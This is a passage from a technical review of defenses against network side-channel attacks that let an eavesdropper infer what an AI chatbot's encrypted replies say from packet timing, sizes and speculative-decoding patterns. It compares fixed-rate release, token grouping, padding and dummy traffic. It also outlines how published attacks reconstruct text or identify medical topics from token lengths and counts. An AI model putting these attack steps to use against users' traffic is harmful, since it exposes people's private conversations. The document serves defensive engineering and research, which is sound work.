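| 20 ms | 0 | 500 ms | 2 | 540 ms |
| 40 ms | 0 | 960 ms | 0 | 960 ms |

A 10 ms clock adds almost no delay, but it nearly doubles reply B's traffic, and the replies still end 150 ms apart. A 40 ms clock ticks once per verification step. Since every step yields at least one token, the queue never empties and all 24-token replies end at the same moment, so the observer learns only the number of tokens. But the user waits about as long as without speculative decoding, which for reply A is three times as long as before.

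If the schedule starts when the first token is ready, the time to first token stays visible. Yan and Zhang point out that holding back only the first token doesn't solve this in a streamed reply, because the model keeps generating in the meantime. The waiting tokens then leave in a burst, which can show how long the gateway held the first one. Their own system delays the whole stream by the same amount, which hides the true start but preserves every later gap, and with it the pattern from speculative decoding. A fixed-rate server can instead start the schedule when the request arrives and send dummies until the first token is ready.

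### What it would have cost on GPT-4o

Carlini and Nasr calculated the overhead of fixed-rate release from the gaps between GPT-4o's packets in 2024. Sending a message every 10 ms adds essentially no delay but increases bandwidth by 50% to 300%. Sending one every 80 ms delays each token by 4 to 13 ms, but at least 90% of messages carry real data, so the extra bandwidth falls below 10%. They consider this overhead acceptable because the gaps have no long tail of very slow tokens, which would require either a very slow schedule or many dummy messages.

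The two ends of this curve are hard to reconcile. If dummies are as large as real messages, 50% to 300% extra traffic on a 10 ms clock means a real token arrived every 15 to 40 ms on average. A gateway that released these tokens every 80 ms would fall behind by 40 to 65 ms with each one, not by 4 to 13 ms. Perhaps tokens arrived more slowly and the dummies, which Carlini and Nasr describe as empty messages, were smaller than real ones. But then an observer could pick out the dummies by their size. The curve's general shape is surely right, since a slower clock must use fewer dummies and cause more delay, but the exact numbers are not reliable enough for a provider to plan around.

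Carlini and Nasr write that a constant output rate defeats their attacks completely. They infer this from the design and report only its overhead, without running an attack on the protected traffic. The inference holds for the gaps between packets and for packet sizes if the clock is exact, but not for the time at which the response ends. The April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, for example, was twice as fast on easy questions. If the clock ran fast enough to add no delay, an easy answer from such a model would still finish in about half as many ticks as a hard answer of the same length.

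An 80 ms interval also allows only 12.5 tokens a second. This may be enough for someone reading along, since adults read English at roughly four words a second. But if a 2026 model generates 100 tokens a second, its long replies would take eight times as long to arrive, and software that needs the complete reply, such as a coding agent, would have to wait the full extra time. Drafting modules are now standard in frontier models, so the intervals that suited GPT-4o in 2024 are a poor guide for current services.

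### Choosing the rate

If the model generates $\lambda$ tokens a second on average and the gateway sends $r > \lambda$ messages a second, a fraction $1 - \lambda/r$ of the messages are dummies. At 50 tokens and 100 messages a second, half the messages are dummies and the traffic doubles.

If $r$ is smaller than $\lambda$, tokens accumulate in the queue and the delay grows with the length of the reply. A reply of $n$ tokens takes $n/r$ seconds instead of $n/\lambda$. If the model makes 100 tokens a second and the gateway releases 50, a 500-token reply takes 10 seconds instead of 5. When the model finishes, 250 tokens are still in the queue, and the last of them waits 5 seconds. The last token of a 5,000-token reply waits 50 seconds. The gateway also needs memory for every unsent token, which is why Liu and colleagues list buffer stability, along with bandwidth and delay, as a constraint on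 such defenses.

Speculative decoding produces tokens in bursts, so even when $r$ equals $\lambda$, the queue can hold several tokens at one moment and none shortly afterwards. Tokens can therefore still be delayed, and a scheduled send can still have no token ready.

A provider would record how fast a model generates tokens on typical requests, simulate several intervals and compare the results. Designers of website defenses do much the same. *Lightening the Load* (2025) describes the standard method for tuning Tamaraw, a fixed-rate defense for web browsing. Designers test a grid of sending rates for each direction of traffic and discard every pair of rates that another pair beats on both bandwidth and time. The remaining pairs form a curve like Carlini and Nasr's, and the choice among them depends on what users will tolerate. A bad choice makes the service slow or wasteful but does not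 bring back the leak from gaps and sizes.

### Why the rate must not follow the reply

Speeding up the clock when tokens come quickly and slowing it down when they don't would save time and bandwidth, but the tick rate would then reveal how fast the model is generating, which is what the clock is supposed to hide. If the gateway ticked every 20 ms for reply A and every 40 ms for reply B, an observer could tell them apart by the second tick.

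*CS-BuFLO* (Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson, 2014) adapts its rate but tries to keep this leak small. It changes the rate only when the amount of data sent passes a power of two, so a transfer of $n$ bytes allows about $\log_2 n$ changes. It bases the new interval on the median gap within recent bursts, which a few unusually fast or slow packets hardly affect, and rounds the result to a power of two. This reduces the leak, but it remains considerable in the worst case. If a 64 KB transfer allows 16 changes and each has four possible intervals, the sequence can carry up to 32 bits. Real transfers would reveal much less, since few of the possible sequences are likely to occur, but the design does not guarantee a low limit.

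The sending rate may safely depend on anything the observer can know anyway. *Pacer* (Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues), a defense for servers in shared data centers, gives the example of a medical site that streams videos in several resolutions. If every video is available in every resolution, a separate rate for each resolution reveals nothing about which video a patient is watching. Similarly, a language model provider could use a different interval for each model, but it could not safely use different intervals for code and prose, because the interval would reveal which one the user was receiving.

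*Lightening the Load* tests a compromise in which every web page starts at the same global rates and later switches to rates that suit a smaller group of pages. The switch can reveal the group, so each group must contain enough pages to hide which one was loaded.

### What earlier fixed-rate systems cost

Most of the experience with this defense comes from efforts to hide which web page someone is loading through an encrypted connection. BuFLO, a design from 2012, sends packets of $d$ bytes every $\rho$ milliseconds for at least $\tau$ milliseconds, and longer if the page has not finished loading. Cai and colleagues report in their review that BuFLO, when simulated with a perfect clock, needed more than 400% extra bandwidth to reduce the best attack to 5% accuracy on 128 pages, where guessing would give 0.8%.

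BuFLO also provides the best evidence of how much the end time leaks. With $\tau$ at zero, the stream stops as soon as the page is complete. One such version used 94% extra bandwidth, and an attack still identified 27.3% of the pages. That success rate implies at least 5.1 bits of min-entropy leakage, even though every packet had the same size and left on schedule.

CS-BuFLO, the adaptive system, was the first of this family to be fully implemented. Cai and colleagues built it into OpenSSH, a common program for encrypted connections, and used it to load 200 popular websites. It used 2.3 to 2.8 times as much bandwidth as the pages needed, and loading took about three times as long. The most successful attack identified 20.6% of the sites against the better-protected version and 34.3% against the lower-overhead version, compared with 79.4% against ordinary SSH.

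Tamaraw returns to fixed rates but sends outgoing packets more slowly, because web traffic is sparser in that direction. It then keeps sending until the number of packets in each direction reaches a multiple of a fixed number, such as 100. All pages that end at the same pair of multiples look alike. Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, could therefore calculate the highest accuracy any attacker could reach, without testing particular classifiers. For 800 equally likely websites, the limit was 3.4% (4.8 bits leaked) with 199% extra bandwidth, compared with 41.5% (8.4 bits) for BuFLO with the same extra bandwidth. With 687% extra bandwidth, Tamaraw lowered the limit to 0.4% (1.7 bits). These limits are averages, so a page of unusual size may still be alone in its group and easy to recognize.

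Pacer handles whole services rather than individual users. Mehta and colleagues call continuous sending at a fixed rate a strawman because it is wasteful when traffic comes in bursts. They give each public class of responses its own schedule, fixed in advance, and start it when a request arrives. On a medical website, the schedules increased bandwidth by 143% on average and cut the server's maximum throughput by 14%, while responses took 10 to 18 times as long as on an unprotected server. With more aggressive schedules, responses took only 3 to 5 times as long, but throughput fell by about 30%.

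The results for video were much better. The time to fetch a five-second segment rose from under 1 ms to 30 ms when the videos were on the same machine, and to 400 ms when they were on a separate one. Neither delay caused pauses, because the player always had several seconds of video in reserve. The padding averaged four times the size of the data, but viewers noticed no difference. A person reading a chatbot's reply is in a somewhat similar position if the text arrives faster than they read.

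### Whether token streams are a better fit

Many researchers consider fixed-rate defenses impractical because of their overhead on web traffic. *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015) doubts that BuFLO and its successors are viable for Tor, where they would make pages take two to three times as long to load. BuFLO and CS-BuFLO would also more than double the traffic.

Carlini and Nasr respond that language models are an easier case. The difference between the fastest and slowest replies is usually small, and their attacks need fairly precise timing, so modest delays are enough. The small difference is to be expected, because a language model generates a reply in steps of similar duration, each yielding at least one token and no more than a handful. A web server, by contrast, may send nothing for a while and then a large image at full speed.

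The amounts of data are also small. A hundred messages a second at 150 bytes each come to 15 kB a second, so even a 300% increase costs little per user compared with running the model. The server can also detect exactly when a reply is complete. Defenses for web traffic had trouble detecting when a page had finished loading. CS-BuFLO relied on a browser plugin to report this, with two seconds of silence as a fallback, and the analysis of Tamaraw assumes that both ends have this information.

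But the comparison slightly favors language models, because much of the overhead of BuFLO and Tamaraw comes from hiding a page's total size, while Carlini and Nasr's version does not hide where the reply ends. The fairer comparison is with BuFLO at $\tau = 0$, which used 94% to 201% extra bandwidth. GPT-4o on the 80 ms clock still does better, with under 10%, but on the 10 ms clock its overhead is in the same range. Reply lengths also vary as widely as web page sizes, so the relative overhead of hiding them would be no lower.

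When a model stops to search the web or run a program, several seconds may pass without a token. The gateway must then either fill the gap with dummies to keep a steady pace or reveal the pause. For an agent that spends most of its time waiting for tools, nearly all the traffic would be dummies.

### Late ticks, buffering and visible dummies

No real clock is exact, and small timing errors can restore the leak. Fu and colleagues connected two protected networks through a pair of Linux gateways that sent equal-sized packets at constant intervals. The attacker tried to work out how much of the traffic was real. As intended, the average gap between packets didn't reveal this, but the variance and entropy of the gaps did. Cai and colleagues, citing later work by Fu's group, attribute such errors to load on the sending computer's processor, which slightly shifts when packets leave.

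Tiny timing differences matter because they can accumulate over the many ticks in a reply. Suppose the timing of each tick differs between two possible replies by a total variation distance of 0.001. If the errors are independent, the distance over 500 ticks can be as large as $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 0.39. At that distance, an ideal attacker could guess which of two equally likely replies was sent and be right about 70% of the time. Differences of a few microseconds would mostly disappear in the noise of a long internet route, so the main danger is from observers close to the server.

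Fu and colleagues found that random intervals protected against all three of their statistics, because the deliberate variation masks the accidental variation. CS-BuFLO accordingly draws each interval at random between zero and twice its target. These random times still count as a schedule here because they do not depend on the content.

The other remedy is to hide the error. Mehta and colleagues found that their sending routine usually ran tens of nanoseconds late, but occasionally tens of microseconds. They therefore start it 35 microseconds early and let it idle until the exact moment to send. To save processor time, the routine prepares all packets due within 120 microseconds together. Two processor cores could then fill 77% of a 10-gigabit link. A language model gateway with a 20 ms clock has much more time to prepare each message.

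After messages leave the gateway, the network may delay or merge them, which is harmless as long as it affects real messages and dummies alike. Pacer pauses its schedule when the network is congested, which reveals only the state of the network. But the speed at which the user's device reads data can depend on the data itself, so when the device signals that it cannot accept more, Pacer keeps sending, but only dummies. Compressing messages after padding them would make the dummies recognizable by size, because a dummy full of zeros shrinks far more than a real token.

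Dummies must also be indistinguishable from real messages in every other way. The gateway has to add padding before it encrypts the message, the user's device has to acknowledge dummies just as it acknowledges text, and the server has to resend any dummy that gets lost. If an implementation took Carlini and Nasr's phrase "empty message" literally, an observer would see short packets at 60 and 140 ms in reply B and could infer that the first and third verification steps had each produced a single token.

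These precautions can work in a real system. Mehta and colleagues proved that a formal model of Pacer's design reveals nothing about the secrets it protects, and then tested the implementation. They streamed four videos from the same class 40 times each and trained a neural network to identify them from the traffic. Without Pacer, the network identified the video with more than 99% confidence from packet gaps alone. It did no better than the 25% expected from guessing when Pacer was running, even when given packet gaps and sizes in both directions.

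## The case for releasing tokens in groups

A fixed clock sends dummies when the model is slow and holds back finished text when the model is fast. Aggregation, or grouping, largely avoids both problems. The gateway collects the tokens from several verification steps and sends them in one packet. Every packet then carries real text, and no token waits longer than it takes to fill one group. When the model finishes, the gateway can send whatever it still holds, so the reply ends as early as it would without a defense. Reply A in the running example would end at 320 ms, compared with 500 ms on the 20 ms clock. Software that needs the complete reply, such as a coding agent, loses no time.

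Grouping tokens can also save bandwidth, because most of a one-token packet is wrapper. If a token averages 4.5 characters and each wrapper takes 150 bytes, a 24-token reply takes about 560 bytes when sent eight tokens at a time, compared with about 3,700 when sent one token at a time.

Releasing tokens in groups gives the observer fewer and less precise measurements. A 500-token reply that takes 200 verification steps arrives as ten packets if the gateway groups 20 steps at a time. The size of a packet reveals only the sum across its steps, so steps yielding 5, 1, 4 and 2 tokens look the same as steps yielding 2, 4, 1 and 5.

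*What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) recommended grouping tokens as a defense against an attack that reconstructs text from the lengths of its tokens, and it contains some early evidence that grouping helps. OpenAI's programming interface (API) for GPT-4 sent tokens in pairs at the time, and the attack recovered the gist of a reply's opening segment 17.7% of the time, even after retraining on pairs. It succeeded 38.2% and 53.0% of the time on two other OpenAI services that mostly sent single tokens.

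### Grouping by steps, by count and by time

The gateway can send a group after a set number of verification steps, after a set number of tokens, or at set times. These rules leave different parts of the pattern visible.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Every four steps | 12 tokens at 160 ms, 12 at 320 ms | 7 at 160 ms, 9 at 320 ms, 8 at 480 ms |
| Every eight tokens | 8 each at 120, 200 and 320 ms | 8 each at 200, 320 and 480 ms |
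| Every 150 ms | 10 at 150 ms, 11 at 300 ms, 3 at 450 ms | 4 at 150 ms, 10 at 300 ms, 8 at 450 ms, 2 at 600 ms |

Grouping by steps leaks the number of tokens in each packet. The first packet leaves at 160 ms in both replies, but it holds 12 tokens in reply A and 7 in reply B. A 24-token reply can produce 2,154 different traces under this rule, so a trace reveals at most 11.1 bits, about half the 22.5 bits possible when every step has its own packet.

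Grouping by count puts eight tokens in every packet but leaks the time it took to produce them. Reply A's first packet leaves at 120 ms and reply B's at 200 ms. There are 434 possible traces, so the leak is limited to 8.8 bits. Both limits assume that all tokens have the same length in bytes and that every step takes exactly 40 ms.

Timed release makes the packet times uniform, but packet sizes again reveal the token counts unless the gateway pads every packet to the same size. With padding, the observer sees only the number of packets. A 24-token reply takes between two and seven intervals of 150 ms, so the number of packets has six possible values and reveals at most 2.6 bits. Each packet would need room for 20 tokens, the most that four steps can produce.

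If every step takes the same time, grouping by steps and timed release give similar traces. But when step times vary, for instance because the server changes the length of its drafts, grouping by steps leaks information through packet times as well as token counts. With early exit, each run of the model yields exactly one token, so grouping by steps is the same as grouping by token count, and only the timing reveals the pattern.

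Two commercial services show the difference between these rules. *NetEcho* tested how often a classifier could identify which of ten medical topics a conversation was about. DeepSeek's API sent the one to three tokens from each step in one packet, and the classifier identified the topic 72.6% of the time from the token counts alone. OpenAI's API for GPT-4o put exactly two tokens in 98% of its packets. Counts alone gave 11.0% accuracy there, about the same as guessing, but the combined length of each pair in characters gave 73.0%. A fixed count can therefore hide the pattern created by speculative decoding while the length of the text in each packet still reveals the topic.

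DeepSeek's packets also kept a separate wrapper for every token. An 804-byte packet consisted of three 264-byte wrappers and 12 characters of text, so an observer could work out the number of tokens by division. A provider that groups tokens should put their text into a single wrapper, which also saves bandwidth.

The way a service divides replies into packets can also reveal which model wrote them. Pouryousef and colleagues estimated that the sizes of packet bursts revealed 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to tell ten models apart. A provider that sends different kinds of questions to different models should use the same grouping rule for every model.

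### Carrying excess tokens into later packets

Packet splitting reduces the leak from token counts. The gateway limits the number of tokens per packet and carries any excess into the packets for later steps. With a limit of three, reply A becomes eight packets of three tokens and still ends at 320 ms. Reply B hardly changes because only one of its steps yields more than three tokens. Its packets hold 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3, 2, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2 tokens.

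Splitting can move tokens to later packets but not to earlier ones, so it hides bursts but not shortages. A lower limit on tokens per step hides more but makes replies take longer. With a limit of one token per step, splitting is the same as using the 40 ms clock, and both replies take 960 ms.

Splitting works better when combined with grouping, because a group of several steps rarely yields very few tokens. Suppose the gateway sends a packet of at most seven tokens every four steps, and sends any remaining tokens at the same interval after the model has finished. Both replies then consist of packets of 7, 7, 7 and 3 tokens at 160, 320, 480 and 640 ms, and an observer cannot tell them apart. Reply A takes twice as long as it would without a defense, and reply B takes a third longer. But the traces match only because, for both replies, the gateway has at least seven tokens ready for every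 packet except the last. A reply that began with steps of 1, 1, 2 and 1 tokens would start with a packet of five, which an observer could distinguish unless the gateway padded it with dummy data.

### How well grouping protects speculative decoding

Wei and colleagues tested grouping by steps against their attack, which tried to identify which of 50 medical questions had been asked. Guessing would succeed 2% of the time. The attacker trained on 20 traces of each question, and the model ran at temperature 0.8. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

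| Steps per packet | LADE | BiLD | REST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 49.2% | 100% |
| 3 | 53.2% | 34% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 40% | 30% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 24.4% | 19.2% | 80.4% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 11.2% | 52% |

When all the questions asked for the symptoms of a disease, releasing the tokens from every 20 steps together lowered the attacker's accuracy from 64.8% to 9.2% for LADE, from 75.2% to 16.8% for BiLD and from 100% to 52% for REST. When the attacker knew only paraphrases of the questions, grouping lowered accuracy from 13.6% to 5.2% for LADE, from 20.4% to 4% for BiLD and from 40% to 17.6% for REST.

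These are large reductions for a defense that adds no data, but small groups give little protection. Groups of three steps reduced the attack's accuracy by less than a third for LADE and BiLD and hardly at all for REST. Even with groups of 20, the attack on REST was correct about half the time.

The defense is less effective for REST because REST takes its drafts from a store of earlier conversations, which held 120,000 conversations in this test. Wei and colleagues explain that these drafts succeed more often than those of LADE and BiLD, and in a more stable pattern from run to run. The answer to a given question therefore tends to speed up in the same passages every time, even at high temperature.

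Grouping does little against a difference that persists over many steps. Suppose one reply averages $\delta$ more tokens per step than another over some passage, and random variation in a single step has standard deviation $\sigma$. If the variation is independent between steps, a packet covering 20 steps differs by

$$20\,\delta \quad \text{with a standard deviation of} \quad \sqrt{20}\,\sigma.$$

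The difference is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times as large relative to the noise as in a single step. An observer who saw all 20 steps separately and averaged them would do no better. Grouping removes only the order of the yields within a packet. This hides most of the pattern in a reply that is recognizable mainly from brief changes in yield, but the group totals still show which long passages match stored text and which don't.

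Wei and colleagues ran LADE on a model with 1.1 billion parameters and BiLD and REST on different 7-billion-parameter models, so some of the difference between the schemes may come from the models. But grouping affected BiLD and REST very differently even though their main models were the same size.

### Simulated batches on commercial traffic

McDonald and Bar Or tested grouping on traffic they had recorded from commercial services. Their simulation first merges packets that arrived at the same moment, then combines every $N$ of the resulting packets into one by adding their sizes and the gaps between them. $N$ counts packets, which can each hold more than one token. Because the simulation uses existing recordings, only the grouping changes, while the model, the server and the questions stay the same.

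Batches of five lowered the attack's AUPRC for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. It fell much more for most of the other models tested, and McDonald and Bar Or conclude that batches of five or more remove most of the risk for the models they tested. They do not know why GPT-4o mini differs. Its answers about money laundering may have a characteristic total length, which batching does not hide, but they did not test this. A provider would have to test grouping on its own model before relying on it.

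This result seems more favorable than that of Wei and colleagues, who found that groups of five steps left most of the attack's accuracy intact. But their attacker was looking for exact questions it had already recorded. Details of a trace that repeat from run to run help more with recorded questions than with the new phrasings in McDonald and Bar Or's test.

### Services that already send tokens in groups

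Some providers already send tokens in groups. McDonald and Bar Or think this is probably meant to reduce the number of network messages or screen updates, not to protect privacy. The table gives their results for seven services, with group sizes they estimated from the text. The precision figures are projections for traffic in which one conversation in 10,000 concerns money laundering.

| Service | Tokens per message | AUPRC | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 10% recall |
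|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% | 2.3% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini from Microsoft | 1.0 | 93.4% | 100% | 2.3% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.0 | 77.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

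Groups of about 55 tokens may not protect much better than groups of 18, despite a large gap in the attack's precision. Against a lighter version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 55.8 tokens per message, the attack had only 0.2% precision at 5% recall. But its overall scores against Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are almost the same, at 83.5% and 84.0%. The gap in precision again comes from very few false alarms in the test, about three for Gemini 1.5 Flash and none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. McDonald and Bar Or also had only about two-thirds of the usual amount of data for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an attack trained on the full amount might do better against it.

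Other differences between services can matter more than grouping. Amazon's Nova Pro sent one token at a time and still gave the attacker less usable precision than Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini ran on both OpenAI's and Microsoft's servers with the same number of tokens per message, yet the attacker's precision at 10% recall was 100% on one and 2.3% on the other. The services also differ in reply length, how much the wording varies and what else each message contains. Low precision against a service that groups its output is therefore weak evidence that grouping was responsible.

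*NetEcho* comes closer to a fair comparison on real traffic. Its tests included GPT-4o's API, which sent tokens in pairs, and a chatbot built on that API, which passed them on to the user one by one. The attack identified the medical topic 92.0% of the time on the chatbot and 73.0% on the API. In a similar test with legal documents, the figures were 89.2% and 80.7%. Pairing tokens seems to have removed some of the leak, but far from all of it.

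The chatbot also shows that tokens have to be grouped on the last connection to the user. A company that builds a product on another provider's model can undo that provider's grouping without noticing, and someone watching the user's network would then see every token separately.

### The wait for each group

Grouping makes text arrive later and in larger pieces. If each step takes $s$ seconds and the gateway sends a packet every $G$ steps, the first text appears after $Gs$ seconds instead of $s$. If every step yields the same number of tokens, a token waits $(G-1)s/2$ seconds on average. With 40 ms steps, sending a packet every four steps delays the first text from 40 to 160 ms and the average token by 60 ms, which few readers would notice. With a packet every 20 steps, the first text appears after 800 ms and the screen then updates every 800 ms.

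When the gateway groups tokens by count, the wait depends on the model's speed. A group of 55 tokens takes 0.55 seconds to fill at 100 tokens a second and 1.1 seconds at 50. A faster model therefore shortens the wait, whereas it loses more of its speed when tokens are released at a fixed interval. The wait also doesn't grow with the length of the reply, because the gateway empties its queue each time it sends a group.

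A provider could send a small first group so that the user sees something quickly, and then send larger ones. This is safe as long as the group sizes, like the rate in fixed-rate release, do not depend on how fast the tokens arrive.

*NetEcho* reports that providers keep their groups small because large ones spoil the experience of watching a reply appear. But small groups gave the weakest protection in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Their 20-step groups protected LADE and BiLD much better, but on a server with 40 ms steps, a chatbot would show new text only every 0.8 seconds and look visibly jerky.

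At the extreme, the gateway sends the whole reply as one group, and the service no longer streams. McDonald and Bar Or advise users worried about the attack to choose services that work this way. The wait for the first word grows with the length of the reply. At 100 tokens a second, it is 5 seconds for a 500-token answer and 50 seconds for a 5,000-token answer. Software that needs the complete reply before it can start waits no longer than it would with streaming.

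Sending a reply all at once removes its internal pattern of packet times and sizes, but an observer can still see its total size and total time. McDonald and Bar Or mention a 2024 attack that estimates the number of output tokens from the total time. When a model classifies inputs, for example, this number can depend on the category it assigns. Speculative decoding also affects the total time. Without streaming, reply A still arrives 160 ms sooner than reply B, and the limit for a 24-token reply is the same 4.3 bits as when an observer sees only the number of steps.

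## The case for padding packets and adding dummy traffic

Padding adds meaningless bytes to the stream, either inside the real packets or as dummy packets between them. Users still get each token as soon as the model generates it, whereas fixed-rate release and grouping hold back text that the model has already written. Padding also adds no work for the GPU.

The main argument for padding is that its overhead is small. McDonald and Bar Or regard bandwidth as a less critical constraint for providers than delay or computing capacity, and they prefer dummy packets to constant timing because tokens still reach the user at full speed. A server that pads the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes, adds a 150-byte wrapper and sends one packet every 40 ms uses about 29 kB a second, far less than a video call. Padding also requires only a small change to the software. It can be a single extra field in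 each message, which the user's program ignores, and several large providers have deployed it this way.

### The attack on token lengths

Providers first added padding because of the attack in *What Was Your Prompt?*, which reconstructs text from the lengths of its tokens. In early 2024, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot sent a new message for nearly every token, and each message repeated the whole reply so far. The difference in size between successive messages was the length of the new token. The sentence "I need more details about your rash." has token lengths of 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, because most tokens include the space before the word.

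Lengths alone leave too many possibilities. A sentence with two blanks, one for a four-letter noun and one for a five-letter noun, has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. The attack narrows them down in four steps:

1. It cuts the sequence into rough sentences at tokens of length 1, which are almost always punctuation.
2. A language model trained for the purpose translates the lengths in the first sentence into text.
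3. A second model translates each later sentence, using its guess for the previous sentence as context.
4. Each model produces several candidates, and the attack keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

The models learned GPT-4's style from public conversations. This helps because chatbots reuse stock phrases, especially at the start of a reply.

In tests on GPT-4 replies, the attack recovered the topic of the opening sentence 53% of the time and nearly its exact meaning 27% of the time. For whole replies, the figures were 38% and 9%. On subjects outside the training data, the topic rate for opening sentences fell to 28%. The standard for matching a topic was also lenient. One reconstruction that met it turned a sentence about alcohol and liver function into one about alcohol and sleep patterns. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI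 products* points out that the attacker cannot check a guess against the real text, and so cannot tell a fluent mistake from a correct answer. Even so, Cloudflare, which runs AI models for customers and relays traffic to other providers' models, considered the risk serious enough to change its products.

### Why equal-length tokens are not enough

The simplest way to hide token lengths is to pad every token to the same length. But with speculative decoding, a packet can hold several tokens, and its size still reveals how many. Sending each token separately would reveal the same pattern through timing instead, as with replies A and B.

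Wei and colleagues tested padding on their 50 medical questions. At temperature 0.3, their attack identified the question 91.6% of the time with LADE and 95.2% with BiLD when packets were not padded. Padding reduced these rates to about 40–50% with LADE and about 80% with BiLD. At temperature 1.0, the rates with padding were about 20% and 30%. Token lengths had clearly helped the attacker, but the number of tokens in each step was often enough to identify the question.

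A provider that uses speculative decoding therefore has to pad the whole packet:

1. The gateway collects all the tokens from one verification step and puts their text into a single wrapper.
2. It adds filler until the text and filler together reach a fixed size, large enough for the most text that one step can produce.
3. It encrypts the packet and sends it at once.
4. The user's software throws the filler away.

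Reply A then becomes eight identical packets and reply B becomes twelve, all sent 40 ms apart. The observer learns only the number of steps, which reveals at most 4.3 bits of information for a 24-token reply. If the steps varied in duration, the packet times would reveal more.

### Random padding

The gateway can instead add a random amount of filler to each packet, with every amount from zero to some maximum $D$ equally likely. This needs far fewer bytes. A packet with 5 bytes of text can then be the same size as one with 10.

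Some sizes remain possible for only one of them, however. If two texts differ by $d$ bytes, a fraction $d/(D+1)$ of the padded sizes for one text could not have come from the other. With $d = 5$, roughly the length of one token, and $D = 48$, that fraction is about 10%. If two replies differ by this much in each of $n$ packets, the chance that at least one packet gives the answer away is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{D+1}\right)^n,$$

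which exceeds 99% for 50 packets. This calculation assumes that the observer knows in advance exactly how much text each packet would hold in both replies. In practice, the model's wording varies, so random padding works best when the same question produces a different trace each time.

Wei and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The table shows how often their attack identified the question at temperature 0.8 and, in brackets, how many times larger the padding made the text portion of the packets.

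| Padding per packet | LADE | BiLD | REST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 49.2% | 100% |
| Random, up to 6 bytes | 25.6% (1.5×) | 26.8% (1.7×) | 90.4% (1.9×) |
| Random, up to 12 bytes | 13.6% (2×) | 11.6% (2.3×) | 75.6% (2.8×) |
| Random, up to 24 bytes | 8.4% (3.1×) | 5.2% (3.6×) | 48% (4.6×) |
| Random, up to 48 bytes | 3.6% (5.1×) | 4.8% (6.3×) | 27.2% (8.2×) |
| Constant, 1,024 bytes in total | 3.2% | 2% | 2% |

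Wei and colleagues give a single figure for constant padding, 230 times. REST, whose traces hardly change from run to run, is again the hardest to protect. When all the questions were about symptoms, the attack on REST was still 34.4% accurate with random padding of up to 48 bytes. When the attacker knew only paraphrases of the questions, the same padding lowered accuracy on REST from 40% to 8.4%.

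For all three schemes, random padding of up to 24 bytes lowered the attack's accuracy more than grouping 20 steps at a time, without delaying any text. However, the attack in these tests used only packet sizes, and grouping also removes some timing information.

Constant padding lowered the classifier's accuracy to between 2% and 4% on all three of Wei and colleagues' question sets, within a few correct answers of guessing. Accuracy was exactly 2% for REST and BiLD, which suggests that the padded traces all looked alike to the classifier. This would be very unlikely if the traces differed in length, so the attacker in this test probably could not use the number of steps, which an attacker on a real service could.

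### What the extra bytes cost

The 230-fold figure overstates how much real packets would grow. Wei and colleagues counted only the text of the tokens and left out the wrapper because its size varies between serving programs. A packet that grows 230-fold to 1,024 bytes must have started with about 4.5 bytes of text, or roughly one token. Real packets are much larger than that before padding.

Cloudflare shows a 95-byte packet that carried the four letters "Port", so 91 bytes were not text. *NetEcho* reports 102 bytes of fixed data per packet for DeepSeek's chatbot and 264 bytes per token for DeepSeek's API. The table uses these figures and the 150 bytes from the running example to estimate how much a packet with 4.5 bytes of text would grow.

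| Wrapper | Packet before padding | Padded to 1,024 bytes of text | Random padding, up to 48 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 bytes (Cloudflare) | 95.5 bytes | 11.7× | 25% larger on average |
| 102 bytes (DeepSeek's chatbot) | 106.5 bytes | 10.6× | 23% larger |
| 150 bytes (running example) | 154.5 bytes | 7.6× | 16% larger |
| 264 bytes (DeepSeek's API) | 268.5 bytes | 4.8× | 9% larger |

Constant padding would therefore increase traffic roughly 5 to 12 times, not 230 times, and random padding would add 9% to 25%.

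The 1,024-byte target is also higher than most services need. Wei and colleagues chose it because some systems can accept up to 128 tokens in one step, but the server in the running example never produces more than five. If it reserved 100 bytes for text, or 20 bytes per token, and carried the rare excess into the next packet, every packet would be 250 bytes long. Reply A would take 2,000 bytes, compared with about 1,300 in the same wrappers without padding. For a service with short drafts, constant padding may therefore increase traffic by only about half, which leaves little reason to choose random padding, since it protects less.

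The wrapper affects security as well as overhead. If every token in a packet keeps its own 264-byte wrapper, one token with up to 48 bytes of filler takes at most a little over 312 bytes, while two tokens take at least 528, so random filler in that range cannot hide the number of tokens. Random padding protects speculative decoding only if the gateway first puts all the text from a step into one wrapper, which Wei and colleagues assumed it does.

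### Injecting dummy packets

Padding inside packets does nothing about the gaps between them. Dummy packets are supposed to obscure both sizes and gaps. McDonald and Bar Or simulated them on recorded traffic from commercial services:

1. They merged real messages that arrived within 5 ms of each other.
2. They inserted dummies at random intervals, which averaged half the usual gap between real messages.
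3. They drew the size of each dummy from a distribution that matched the real sizes. Where a service repeated the whole reply in every message, so that sizes kept growing, they made each dummy somewhat larger than the message before it.

At this rate there are about two dummies for every real message, in line with their estimate that traffic grows to two or three times its normal volume. The method's weakness is that real messages leave as soon as they are ready, rather than on a fixed clock. In the running example, real packets would still leave every 40 ms, and an observer who knew that interval could ignore most of the dummies.

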